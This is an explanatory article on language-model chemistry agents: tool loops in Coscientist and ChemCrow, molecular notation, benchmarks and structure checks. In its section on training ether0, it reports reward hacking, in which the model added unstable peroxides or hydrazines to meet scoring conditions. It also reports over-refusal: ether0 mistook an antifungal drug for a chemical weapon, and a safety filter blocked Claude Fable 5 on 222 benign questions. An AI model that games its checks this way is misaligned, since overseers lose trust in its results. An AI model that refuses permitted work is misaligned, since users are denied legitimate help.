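# Language model agents for chemistry and laboratory protocols

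## What a chemistry agent is and what its work involves

A chemistry agent is a language model that works through a chemical task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing again. An action might be a literature search, a calculation of how much of a substance to weigh out, or a batch of commands for a robot that moves liquids. Research groups have built such agents since 2023, mostly for organic chemistry, the chemistry of carbon compounds. People use them to plan syntheses, write and repair laboratory procedures, run instruments and pick the next experiment. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) defines an agent somewhat more loosely, as a language model with tools for interacting with its surroundings. This definition also includes systems that only collect data from papers.

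The base model is the language model on its own, which takes in text and produces text. A tool is a program or instrument that the model can call, such as a search engine, a route planner or a pipetting robot. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, justified adding tools by noting that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or turn a systematic chemical name into the structure it stands for. A calculator and a name converter do these tasks exactly.

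The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It supplies the prompts, runs the tools, stores what has happened so far and applies any checks. When the model's text contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model works from next. The model acts on equipment only through this process, so a robot arm moves when the model writes some text and the harness passes it on as code.

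### One compound, from idea to measured product

Aspirin is a convenient example because students make it in introductory laboratory courses, though nobody needs an agent to make it. A medicinal chemist's target is more often a compound that no one has made before, but the stages of the work are the same. These stages determine which ideas get tested, since scientists can generally test only the molecules they can make or otherwise obtain, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry*.

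The target first has to be in a form that software can handle. Chemists use SMILES, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Aspirin in SMILES is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Its formula, C9H8O4, isn't enough because it only counts atoms, and caffeic acid has the same formula. Each letter here is an atom, C for carbon and O for oxygen, and the notation leaves out most hydrogens because a reader can work them out. Neighbouring letters share a bond, and an equals sign marks a double bond. Parentheses hold a side branch, so C(=O) is a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, here the six-carbon ring of benzene, and the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close it. From left to right, the string describes a two-carbon group (acetyl), an oxygen that links it to the ring, the ring itself, and an acid group on the neighbouring ring carbon.

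A model could take over some of the work even here, by suggesting a compound with a wanted property or checking whether a supplier already sells it. It would have to read and write these strings accurately, because a small change can make a string describe a different substance. CC(=O)Oc1ccc(cc1)C(=O)O has the same atoms and groups as aspirin, but the acid group is on the far side of the ring, so it is a different substance. One substance can also have several strings, and O=C(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O is another one for aspirin.

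The route comes next. A reaction turns substances into other substances by breaking and forming chemical bonds. A reagent is a substance that the chemist adds to bring the reaction about, though chemists often use the word for the starting materials too. To make aspirin, the chemist combines salicylic acid with acetic anhydride. The SMILES string for salicylic acid, Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, is the aspirin string without the initial CC(=O), which acetic anhydride supplies. A few drops of strong acid serve as the catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. A solvent is the liquid in which the other substances dissolve. Here the chemist adds more acetic anhydride than the reaction needs, and the surplus serves as the solvent.

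For a less familiar target, the chemist uses retrosynthesis, which means working backwards by asking which simpler molecules could combine to make it, then how to make those, until suppliers sell all the starting materials. A language model could propose the route from its training, look for a published one, or call a planning program. It would need to know the limits of reactions more than a list of them. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, mention nitroaniline, a benzene ring with one nitrogen-and-hydrogen group and one nitrogen-and-oxygen group. Attaching the second group directly to a ring that already carries the first gives a mixture with very little of the desired product, even though it looks like the obvious plan.

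Many routes to drug-like molecules depend on a coupling reaction, which joins two molecular fragments, usually with a metal catalyst. In a Suzuki coupling, one fragment carries a boron group, the other carries a halogen such as bromine, and palladium helps form a carbon–carbon bond where those groups were. The simplest case joins two benzene rings into biphenyl. Palladium-catalyzed couplings earned Richard Heck, Ei-ichi Negishi and Akira Suzuki the 2010 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Stoughton, in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, connects the award to the reactions' large role in drug development. The Chan–Lam coupling joins carbon to nitrogen, a bond that is common in medicines. Coupling reactions appear often in work on agents, partly because they are useful and probably also because they have many adjustable parts.

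Once the chemist has a route, they write a protocol that gives the steps, quantities and conditions of the procedure. Molecules react by number, not by weight, so the chemist has to convert each quantity to moles (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules). Two grams of salicylic acid is about 14.5 millimoles, and five milliliters of acetic anhydride is about 53 millimoles. The salicylic acid will run out first, so it is the limiting reagent and limits how much aspirin can form. The protocol also has to cover the order of addition, the temperature, the time, and the steps for isolating and purifying the product.

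Writing protocols seems to suit language models because protocols are text and many have been published. A model would still have to supply details that published procedures leave to the reader's training, such as how slowly to add a reagent or what the mixture should look like before the next step, and adapt the procedure to the equipment and scale at hand. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models can produce plausible but incorrect information and that their outputs vary at random, so people need to validate them carefully. Giving a model a calculator helps prevent arithmetic errors but doesn't help when a correct calculation starts from the wrong reaction.

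Next, a person or a robot runs the reaction. A chemist at the bench uses flasks and a hotplate, while an automated laboratory often uses a liquid handler, a robot that measures and moves small volumes of liquid between wells or vials. The usual container is a plastic plate with a grid of 96 small wells, a format that laboratories adopted widely in the early 1990s, according to Oh and colleagues. The robot's instructions must specify which well to draw from, which well to fill and how much to move. If the protocol calls for 10 micromoles of a reagent and the stock solution holds 0.1 moles per liter, the robot must move 100 microliters, and every reagent in every well needs the same kind of calculation. A model can do these calculations and write the code if it has the plate layout, the stock concentrations and the exact commands that the particular machine accepts. Those commands change as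 manufacturers release new parts, so what a model learned in training may be out of date, and a tool that searches the current manual is very useful.

High-throughput experimentation uses plates and robots to run hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel. Molecule.one says in *Research Partnerships* that its laboratory can run 12,000 microliter-scale reactions a week, enough to fill 125 plates of 96 wells. A person can't sensibly write out 12,000 recipes one at a time, so designing the experiment becomes a job in itself.

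After a reaction, the chemist has to find out what formed and how much of it. Chromatography separates a mixture by sending it through a column in which different substances travel at different speeds. Mass spectrometry then measures the masses of the molecules and of the fragments they break into. The chemist compares both results with those from a pure sample of the expected product. Mass alone may not identify a compound, since molecules with the same formula, such as aspirin and caffeic acid, have the same mass. A model could write the analysis code, match signals to compounds and summarize the results, but it would need information on which by-products could be mistaken for the product and what a failed measurement looks like.

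Chemists care most about the yield, the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the most that could have formed. The two grams of salicylic acid could give at most about 2.6 grams of aspirin, so 2.0 grams would be a 77% yield. Losses compound over a longer route, and three steps in a row at 50% leave 12.5%. A low-yielding reaction can therefore make an otherwise promising molecule impractical to produce. In high-throughput work, chemists estimate the yield from an instrument's signal rather than weighing the product from each well. Very small reactions can also produce effects that vanish at larger scale, so chemists usually repeat the important reactions by hand in ordinary glassware before they publish.

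If the yield is poor, the chemist changes the conditions and tries again, traditionally altering one variable at a time. This can miss the best combination, because the best solvent for one catalyst may be a bad one for another. Testing every combination of just eight catalysts, ten solvents, six bases and four temperatures would take 1,920 runs. Bayesian optimization uses past results to fit a statistical model that predicts how well untried conditions will work and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the next experiment by weighing conditions that look good against conditions about which little is known. A language model could choose the next experiment itself or call an optimizer as a tool. Either way, it would have to distinguish a real improvement from the ordinary variation between repeat runs.

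### Advising, instructing a machine and directing a loop

Agents can be involved in this work to different degrees. At the lightest, an agent only advises a chemist at the bench. It suggests a route, a protocol or a guess about why an earlier attempt failed, and the chemist is free to ignore it. Because the chemist reviews each suggestion before trying it, this arrangement protects well against errors the chemist can recognize, but not much against others.

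An agent can also write instructions that a machine runs. A chemist told to add 100 milliliters to a 10-milliliter flask would stop and ask, but a robot stops only if someone has built in a check for that mistake. The appeal of these agents is that they make it easier to use automated labs, including cloud laboratories, which scientists control from a distance. Gabe Gomes, who led the team behind the early agent Coscientist, told Duffy (2023), in *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, that the need to write code is one of the most significant barriers to using automated labs. An agent that turns plain language into working code removes much of that barrier. Coscientist could also write for people, since its command for experiments either ran code on the hardware or produced a procedure for a person to carry out.

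An agent is most deeply involved when it directs a closed loop, in which each round's results determine the next round's experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes a closed loop at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and bake powders overnight, measure the products and feed each result into the next experiment. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the robots can't always recover, and a graduate student gets an alert at night. Closed loops are older than language-model agents. Oh and colleagues date them to the late 2010s, when other kinds of machine learning proposed the experiments. Such an optimizer searches among options that people have listed. The main reason to use a language model in the loop is that it can also read the literature and suggest an ingredient nobody listed.

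These degrees concern who makes the decisions, not who does the manual work. When Coscientist ran its coupling reactions, people carried the plates between machines, but Boiko and colleagues report that humans made no decisions. The balance was nearly the opposite in OpenAI's 2026 campaign with Molecule.one, which OpenAI calls "near-autonomous". An automated laboratory ran thousands of reactions, but chemists chose which of the model's proposals to test, corrected experimental details, helped to prepare materials and repeated key experiments by hand.

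### From 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the first chemistry agents followed within months. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, from November 2023, describes seven GPT-4 assistants that divided research on a class of porous crystals, from reading the literature to laboratory operations. The Coscientist paper appeared on 20 December 2023. Another group developed ChemCrow, an agent with 18 chemistry tools, in parallel and published it in a journal on 8 May 2024.

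For some time, most work consisted of demonstrations of this kind. In catalysis, the February 2026 review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* still classed most language-model studies as proofs of concept, with constrained tasks, hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight.

The larger reaction campaigns came later that year. OpenAI and Molecule.one started theirs with GPT-5.4 on 4 March 2026 and announced it on 17 June. On 30 November, Molecule.one announced another campaign, a 31-day project with Google's Gemini 4, in *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* also describes this project as near-autonomous. The base models came from rival companies, but both campaigns relied on Maria, Molecule.one's combination of chemistry software and automated laboratory, so they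 are not independent tests of Maria.

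## How the model calls tools in Coscientist and ChemCrow

Coscientist and ChemCrow, the two agents from 2023, both ran on GPT-4 and used much the same loop. The loop is easiest to follow in ChemCrow, where every step has a label. The harness first sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's purpose and input. The prompt also includes instructions to prefer the tools to the model's own memory and to write in a fixed format, which Bran and colleagues took from ReAct, an earlier work on language models. The model begins with a "Thought", a short passage about where the task stands and what to do next. Then it writes the name of a tool after "Action" and the tool's input after "Action Input".

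At that point the harness pauses the model, which could otherwise write a plausible result itself. The tool's real result comes back under the label "Observation", and the model continues with a new Thought, which may keep the plan or change it. For example, if a starting material turns out to be too expensive, the model might propose another route.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another action, but the harness can also end it. ChemCrow's harness stops if a safety check finds the requested molecule on a list of chemical weapons, and Boiko and colleagues limited one test of Coscientist to 20 rounds.

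### Coscientist's planner and its four commands

Coscientist's main module is the Planner, a GPT-4 chat session. Its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any request, defines four commands: GOOGLE, DOCUMENTATION, PYTHON and EXPERIMENT. The harness sends the output of every command, including search results and error reports, to the Planner as a user message, just as it sends the scientist's request.

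The GOOGLE command passes a question to a second language model, the Web Searcher. This model writes search queries, opens pages and sends an answer back, so the Planner depends on another model's reading of the sources. When Coscientist prepared its coupling reactions, about half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia.

DOCUMENTATION searches equipment manuals. For the Opentrons OT-2, a liquid handler, Boiko and colleagues put the manual's "Getting Started" page in the system prompt and converted the other sections into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The harness also converts the Planner's query into an embedding and fetches the sections whose embeddings are closest. For example, a query about heating and shaking mixtures brings up the section on hardware modules.

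The team used the same method for Emerald Cloud Lab, a cloud laboratory with its own programming language, which GPT-4 could not write without documentation. The search covered 114 functions for running experiments. A separate GPT-4 model then summarized the instructions for the chosen function, and the Planner used the summary to write the code.

The PYTHON command runs code for calculations, such as finding the volume of each reagent. It doesn't use a language model, and it runs the code in an isolated software environment to protect the user's computer from anything unexpected. EXPERIMENT sends code to the laboratory equipment or writes out a procedure for a person. The team could give Coscientist another instrument by adding a command, as they did with UVVIS, which passes a plate to a reader that measures how much light each well absorbs.

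One of the coupling experiments required the OT-2's heater–shaker, a module that Opentrons released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist searched for the reactions, calculated the volumes and wrote a protocol in Python, but it used the wrong name for one of the heater–shaker's commands. These names, such as `set_and_wait_for_shake_speed`, must match exactly for the command to run. The harness returns a failed command's output to the Planner like any other result. After seeing the error, the Planner searched the documentation, rewrote the protocol and ran the corrected version successfully.

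The software detected this mistake without human help. The case was favorable, though, because the error stopped the code immediately and the correct name was in a manual that the Planner could search.

### ChemCrow, from a name to a route

ChemCrow has more tools than Coscientist, and most of them do a single narrow chemical task. Bran and colleagues counted 17 tools in an early preprint and 18 in the 2024 journal version, although the journal version's methods section describes 19, in four families. In the preprint, ChemCrow planned syntheses without running them. In the journal version, it also ran four syntheses on a robotic platform from IBM.

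| Family | What the tools do |
| --- | --- |
| General | Search the web; search scientific papers; run Python code; ask the user a question |
| Molecules | Convert a name to SMILES; find a registry number; look up a price; calculate molecular weight; list the reactive groups; compare two molecules; propose a variant; check for patents |
| Safety | Check lists of chemical weapons and their precursors; check for explosives; summarize hazards |
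| Reactions | Name a reaction; predict its product; plan a route; run a synthesis on a robot |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make paracetamol and what precautions to take. Most of the chemistry tools need a structure rather than a name, so the model first calls Name2SMILES. This tool looks the name up in a commercial catalogue. If that fails, it tries PubChem, a large public database of chemicals. If both fail, it uses a program that works out structures from systematic names. For paracetamol, the tool returns CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1.

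A request for a synthesis also triggers two safety checks, even if the model doesn't call them. The first compares the molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. A match ends the run, and a close resemblance produces a warning. The second looks up whether PubChem classes the substance as explosive, and paracetamol passes both checks.

The model can now give the structure to ReactionPlanner. This tool calls a separate IBM model built for chemical reactions, and a search program extends its predictions to routes with several steps. For paracetamol, a standard route combines 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride, the same reagent as in the aspirin synthesis. Here it attaches the CC(=O) group to a nitrogen instead of an oxygen. The planner turns the route into machine-readable steps with solvents and conditions, and a language model rewrites these steps in ordinary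 English. Another tool summarizes the hazards, and GPT-4 combines everything into a final answer.

If the user wants a robot to make the compound, ReactionExecute starts its own smaller loop. The robotic platform checks the planned steps and may report a problem such as too little solvent. A language model changes the steps and resubmits them until the platform accepts them. The tool then prompts the user for permission to start. It returns a success message as soon as the run launches, so the message doesn't mean that the robot has made any paracetamol.

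### Where the loop breaks

Formatting failures are easy to detect. In 2023 GPT-3.5, the weaker predecessor of GPT-4, often broke the format the harness required. In one Coscientist test, it produced few usable answers even though the harness returned an error whenever it could not parse a message. Such a failure wastes a run but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Failures in which every tool returns normal-looking output are more serious.

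The model may choose the wrong tool because it has little more than a short description of each. ChemCrow's web search is the fallback when it is unclear which tool fits. The search returns extracts from the first page of Google results, which enter the text as an Observation, just as a chemical database entry would. If the model searches the web for a property it could have calculated, it may get a figure for a different compound.

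The model may also give the right tool the wrong input. If it writes the string for aspirin with the acid group on the far side of the ring, the planner will look for a route to that other compound. Calculating the molecular weight would not reveal the mistake, because the two compounds weigh the same. A harness could catch it by converting the string back into a name and comparing that with the request, but someone has to think to add this check. Bran and colleagues note that any tool is useless if the model's reasons for calling it are flawed or the input is garbage.

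Tools make mistakes too, and the model may have no reason to doubt them. ChemCrow's patent check uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry it holds but sometimes reports a match for one it doesn't. The model could then drop a usable molecule because of a patent that doesn't exist. When PubChem has no information for the hazard summary, GPT-4 may fill the gap from memory, although it has to say so. What looks like a looked-up fact can then come from the base model's memory, which the tools were supposed to replace.

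Physical equipment can fail in ways that don't show up in the code. Coscientist wrote valid code for Emerald Cloud Lab to analyze a caffeine sample, and the laboratory ran it successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as evidence that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

Even if every tool works, the model can draw the wrong conclusion from the results. In another test, Coscientist had to find out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It took samples, requested light measurements and wrote code to find the wavelength that each sample absorbed most strongly. It still needed a prompt telling it to think about how colors absorb light, because the color a liquid absorbs most strongly is not the color a person sees. A yellow liquid, for example, absorbs mostly blue and violet light.

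An early mistake can do a lot of damage because the model bases later steps on earlier results. A wrong structure leads to a wrong route, then to wrong quantities and a wrong shopping list, all of which may be consistent with one another. As a rough illustration, if each step were correct 95% of the time, errors were independent and nothing caught them, a 20-step run would be free of errors only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure would be about 82%. These estimates are too pessimistic for coding errors, which software often catches, but probably closer to the truth for errors that produce no message.

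### How harnesses changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer harnesses often divide the work among several agents. Coscientist already did this to some extent, using separate language models for planning and searching. *AutoLabs*, a paper from June 2026, presents a multi-agent system with self-correction for chemical experiments. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reported on teams of agents that worked with human experts on open problems, some of them in chemistry. A second agent may well catch a mistake the first one missed, but if both run on the same base model, they may share the same gaps in chemistry knowledge.

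Agent runs have also become longer. *Speak to a Protein* describes Kosmos, a research agent that works for hours on a single task, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code. Longer runs give an agent more chances to check its work, but also more steps in which an unnoticed error can spread.

Developers can also share what they build more easily now. Agent Skills package instructions for a particular kind of work. Google describes them in *Authoring Google Antigravity Skills* as a lightweight, open format. Each skill in Google DeepMind's collection is a folder containing a main instruction file, helper scripts and sometimes reference documents. A skill can therefore give the model both instructions for a job and the programs to do it.

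A current example is Google DeepMind's set of cheminformatics skills, which run in Antigravity, Google's platform for agents. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced them on 3 November. The demonstration starts from two lung cancer drugs, crizotinib and its successor lorlatinib, whose molecule forms a large ring. According to WATTBA's *Google DeepMind geeft AI-agent vaardigheden voor scheikunde* (2026), the agent collected thousands of related compounds from papers and patents, removed irrelevant ones such as solvents, and kept 568. It then examined which small changes made compounds more potent, trained models to predict potency, and proposed new ring-shaped molecules with routes for making them. The work took about an hour, and Google says it usually takes chemists days.

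As in ChemCrow, the language model plans the work, searches databases and interprets results, while RDKit, a chemistry program, does the molecular calculations. The skills also include advice on method, such as preferring to split data by date when training a predictor, so that the agent tests it on newer compounds than those it learned from (Park, 2026, *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*).

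Park also read the predictors' test scores off the demonstration screen. They were 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each test used only 15 to 17 compounds, so the scores are uncertain. The code ran and returned numbers, but an agent that relied on the predicted potencies could easily pick the wrong molecules to make. Google presents the designs as hypotheses for chemists to test in the laboratory.

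## Reading and writing molecular structures

The model needs to read the structure it receives and write the intended structure correctly, because a wrong structure leads to a wrong synthesis route.

A molecule is a graph whose points are atoms and whose lines are bonds. SMILES writes this graph as a line of text by recording one walk through the atoms, and the reader has to rebuild the graph from it. A chemist can avoid this by looking at a drawing, but a language model usually gets only the string, split into tokens, the chunks of text it processes as units. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) pointed out that these tokens need not correspond to parts of the molecule. One token might cover three ring carbons, and another might join a bracket to the oxygen after it.

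### Aspirin in two strings

Aspirin's string, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, contains nine carbons, counting both C and c, and four oxygens. The number of hydrogens follows from how many bonds each atom forms, which is four for carbon. The first carbon in the string has only one neighbour, so it carries three hydrogens. Four of the six ring carbons have no side group and carry one hydrogen each. The last oxygen carries one more, and the other atoms carry none. The total is eight hydrogens, so the formula is C9H8O4.

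*Back to Basics* (2026) uses the molecular formula to test whether a model can read a structure, since a model can't reliably count the hydrogens without understanding the bonds. In *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, got only 3.0% of formulas right from SMILES, but 80.0% when the input spelled out the structure.

Rings cause a different problem, because atoms that bond to each other can be far apart in the string. In aspirin's string, the two ring carbons marked 1 are bonded, but four other carbons come between them. One carries the oxygen attached to the acetyl group, and the other carries the acid group. A model that treats nearby characters as nearby atoms would wrongly place these two groups far apart.

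The string c1ccc(C(=O)O)c(OC(C)=O)c1 also represents aspirin. It starts at an unsubstituted ring carbon, reaches the acid before the ester, and writes both groups as side branches. The atom counts are the same, but now the first and last carbons in the string bond to each other. Software can produce a single string for each molecule, called the canonical SMILES, by always ordering the atoms according to the same rules.

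Small changes to a string can have very different effects. Replacing the final O in the first aspirin string with N turns the acid into an amide, a real compound with the formula C9H9NO3. Changing the second 1 to a 2 leaves two rings open, so the string describes no molecule. Changing the first equals sign to #, the sign for a triple bond, leaves the string grammatical but gives a carbon five bonds, so software rejects it too.

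### What models got wrong in tests

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested these skills with ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 short-answer questions. The questions fall into eight categories, from counting carbons to predicting the product of a simple reaction, and the models had to answer without tools. The best reasoning models of early and mid-2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, got 50% to 57% right. Models without such reasoning got 3% to 7%. On carbon counting, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 4%, while its reasoning model o3-mini scored 70% to 92%, depending on the reasoning setting.

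One ChemIQ task shows that a model's accuracy can depend on which of several equivalent strings it is given for a molecule. Runcie and colleagues marked two atoms in a molecule and asked how many bonds lay on the shortest path between them. At its highest setting, o3-mini answered 89% of these questions correctly from canonical strings, but its performance fell by roughly 40% when the strings listed the atoms in random order. The canonical strings always began at one of the marked atoms, so a model could often count along the string to the other. A model that rebuilt the whole graph each time should do about equally well on both kinds of string.

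Names are another source of mismatches. ChemIQ asked models to write systematic names for drug-like molecules, and accepted any name that the program OPSIN converted back to the right structure. The reasoning models scored 29% to 44%, while earlier models had scored close to zero. Numbering the positions on fused rings, which share a bond, was especially hard. On simple molecules with three halogens attached, o3-mini was right at least 80% of the time for single rings but only about 20% of the time for fused ones. An agent that searches the literature under a wrong name may collect data on a different compound.

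The inconsistency extends beyond SMILES. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, gave 16 models the same molecules in nine notations, across eight tasks. No notation was best for every task. All 16 models were best at matching a molecule to a description when given systematic names. Notations that list every atom and bond did better for counting the atoms and groups that take part in hydrogen bonds. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on that task rose from 81% with SMILES to 98% with one of these notations. Most of the models were small, and the two commercial ones were mid-tier, so the gaps may be narrower in the strongest models.

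Writing a structure seems to be harder than reading one. The ChemIQ researchers separated the two skills in a later study, *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026), which introduced MolJSON, a format that labels each atom and lists which atoms are bonded. GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, but MolJSON to SMILES only 48.3% of the time. It could evidently read many structures that it couldn't write as SMILES. When asked to design a molecule with two fused rings to a specification, it succeeded 42% of the time in SMILES and 92% in MolJSON.

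This suggests an easy improvement: a harness could ask the model for a list of atoms and bonds and have software convert it to SMILES. The lists use many more tokens than SMILES strings, though GPT-5 needed less reasoning to find paths in them. Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting and excluded molecules with stereochemistry, so the absolute scores and the advantage of lists may not carry over to harder tasks.

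### Mirror images, drawings and spectra

Stereochemistry is the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Two molecules with the same bonds can be mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and the body may respond to them differently. SMILES marks the handedness of an atom with @ or @@. Dropping one character from @@ can change the string to describe the mirror image, and dropping the whole mark leaves the handedness unspecified.

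Images made molecular structures harder for the models of 2024 to read. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) tested four models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a benchmark called MaCBench. On average, the models matched hand-drawn molecules to the right SMILES string 80% of the time but assigned stereochemistry correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing. So they could often recognize a drawing and still miss the wedges and dashes that show which bonds point toward or away from the viewer.

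The models had similar trouble with spectra, the plots of measurements that chemists use to work out a structure. In MaCBench, they answered 35% of questions about images of mass spectra and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra correctly. NMR shows the surroundings of particular atoms, usually hydrogen or carbon, as a series of peaks. ChemIQ provided simulated NMR peaks as text, along with the formula, and the 2025 reasoning models found the structure for 73% to 94% of molecules with up to ten non-hydrogen atoms. The models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but Alampara and colleagues also gave the same models the same information as images and as text, and the models did better with text every time. An agent connected to an instrument should probably receive the list of peaks, with or without a picture of the plot. The MaCBench scores are two years old and shouldn't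 be taken as a measure of current models.

### Valid strings and correct strings in 2026

The models of summer 2026 are much better at writing SMILES than those of a year earlier. In *MolLangData*, Cai, He and colleagues (2026) gave models detailed English descriptions of molecules and asked for the SMILES strings. The main test had 1,972 descriptions that had passed accuracy checks involving other models and human experts. GPT-5, from August 2025, wrote a valid string 72.46% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, did so 99.65% of the time. A valid string counted as exact only if software found it to be the same molecule, including stereochemistry and charge.

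A valid string can still be wrong, however. The last column below, calculated from Cai and colleagues' figures, gives the share of each model's wrong answers that a validity check alone would catch.

| Model | Valid | Exactly right | Wrong answers caught by a validity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 27.33% | 12.53% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.69% | 68.21% | 39% |
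| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.82% | 81.44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.38% | 92.95% | 23% |

A validity check catches most of the small model's mistakes but misses nearly nine in ten of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. About one in six of Gemini's answers is a well-formed string for the wrong molecule. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their wrong answers are strings that parse correctly.

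Safety filters also stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering 222 of the 1,972 questions. On a separate set of 200 expert-written descriptions, it answered 196 and got 92.35% of those exactly right.

### Training a model to answer with molecules

FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, tried to improve the model itself rather than give it more tools. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, ether0, which reasons in English and answers with a molecule or reaction in SMILES. The team started from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

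ether0's training set had 640,730 problems. Some required the structure of a named compound or the product of a reaction, and software can compare those answers with a known one. Others required any molecule with a given formula, or a more soluble version of a compound. A separate model predicted solubility, so on those problems ether0 learned from predictions rather than measurements.

The team first trained the model to imitate 14,021 shortened examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They kept examples with wrong answers because this stage was meant to teach the habit of reasoning and the answer format. They then trained seven specialist versions on different groups of tasks. Each specialist wrote four or six answers to each problem, and training favored the answers that scored above the group's average. A specialist learned almost nothing from a problem if all its answers got the same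 score, so the team kept returning to problems with mixed results. Finally, they trained one general model on the specialists' successful answers and gave it another round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

The model ether0 scored higher than the general-purpose models it was compared with, including OpenAI's o1, on every type of open-answer question. It reached 70% on reaction prediction after training on 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialized model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test. On multiple-choice questions about properties such as toxicity or smell, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%.

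Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 also lost its general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation during training, and they didn't train it to call tools. It is therefore a poor choice for running an agent's loop, though another model could call it as a tool. In tests by Raja and colleagues, ether0 did worse than the model it was trained from on nearly every task. It counted atoms correctly 19.5% of the time, against 36.0% for the original, and it once refused a request because it mistook an antifungal drug for a chemical weapon. The answer format may explain some of this gap, since many of the questions called for a number or a yes or no, and ether0 was trained to answer with molecules.

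Reinforcement learning also exposed gaps in the scoring. The model could reach a required number of oxygens by adding peroxides, groups with two linked oxygens that are often unstable. It could raise predicted solubility by adding hydrazines, which have two linked nitrogens. Both kinds of answer met the stated conditions. The team added a plausibility check that breaks a proposed molecule into its rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, then rejects it if any piece is absent from a large collection of known molecules. This cautious rule will also reject a good molecule that contains a new ring.

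Others have built on the approach. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), the ether0 tasks are now a training environment in NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's open-source software for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues used similar methods to train the small Qwen model from the table only to turn descriptions into structures. The share of its answers that matched exactly rose from 12.53% to 84.99%, higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's. On two sets of descriptions written by experts, it scored 65% and 72%, so part of the gain depended on the style of description it had trained on.

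### What structure-checking software can catch

An agent can look up the string for a known compound, as ChemCrow does, instead of writing it from memory. It can also check any string with a program such as RDKit before using it. How many errors the program can catch depends mostly on whether it has something reliable to compare the string with.

| Error | Can software catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| Broken syntax, such as an open ring | Yes, from the string alone |
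| Impossible bonding, such as five bonds on a carbon | Yes, from the string alone |
| Equivalent strings treated as different molecules | Yes, by converting both to canonical SMILES |
| Wrong number of atoms | Yes, if the correct formula is known |
| Name and structure that don't match | Usually, if a converter can read the name |
| Lost or reversed stereochemistry | Only if a trusted source specifies it |
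| Valid string for the wrong compound | Only with a trusted structure, or if the string breaks another known requirement |
| Misread drawing or spectrum | Only if other evidence contradicts the answer |

Even a crude comparison, such as checking the number of atoms, helps catch faulty descriptions of molecules. While building their dataset, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write descriptions of known molecules and count the non-hydrogen atoms in each description. They discarded any description whose count didn't match the molecule. In a sample of 2,000, this removed 34 of the 62 faulty descriptions, along with 13 good ones. The other 28 faulty descriptions had the right number of atoms but were wrong in other ways, for instance because a side group was in the wrong place.

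The isomer of aspirin with its acid group on the far side of the ring would pass the same test. Comparing its canonical string with aspirin's reveals the error, provided the harness has a record that the user wanted aspirin. If the model wrote down the wrong target, the name and the structure can match and both be wrong.

New compounds are the hardest case because no database holds the intended structure. Software can check the string against the user's requirements, but many molecules may meet them. The harness can also draw the molecule and show it to the chemist before planning starts, since a misplaced group is much easier to see in a drawing than in text.

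## Planning a synthesis route

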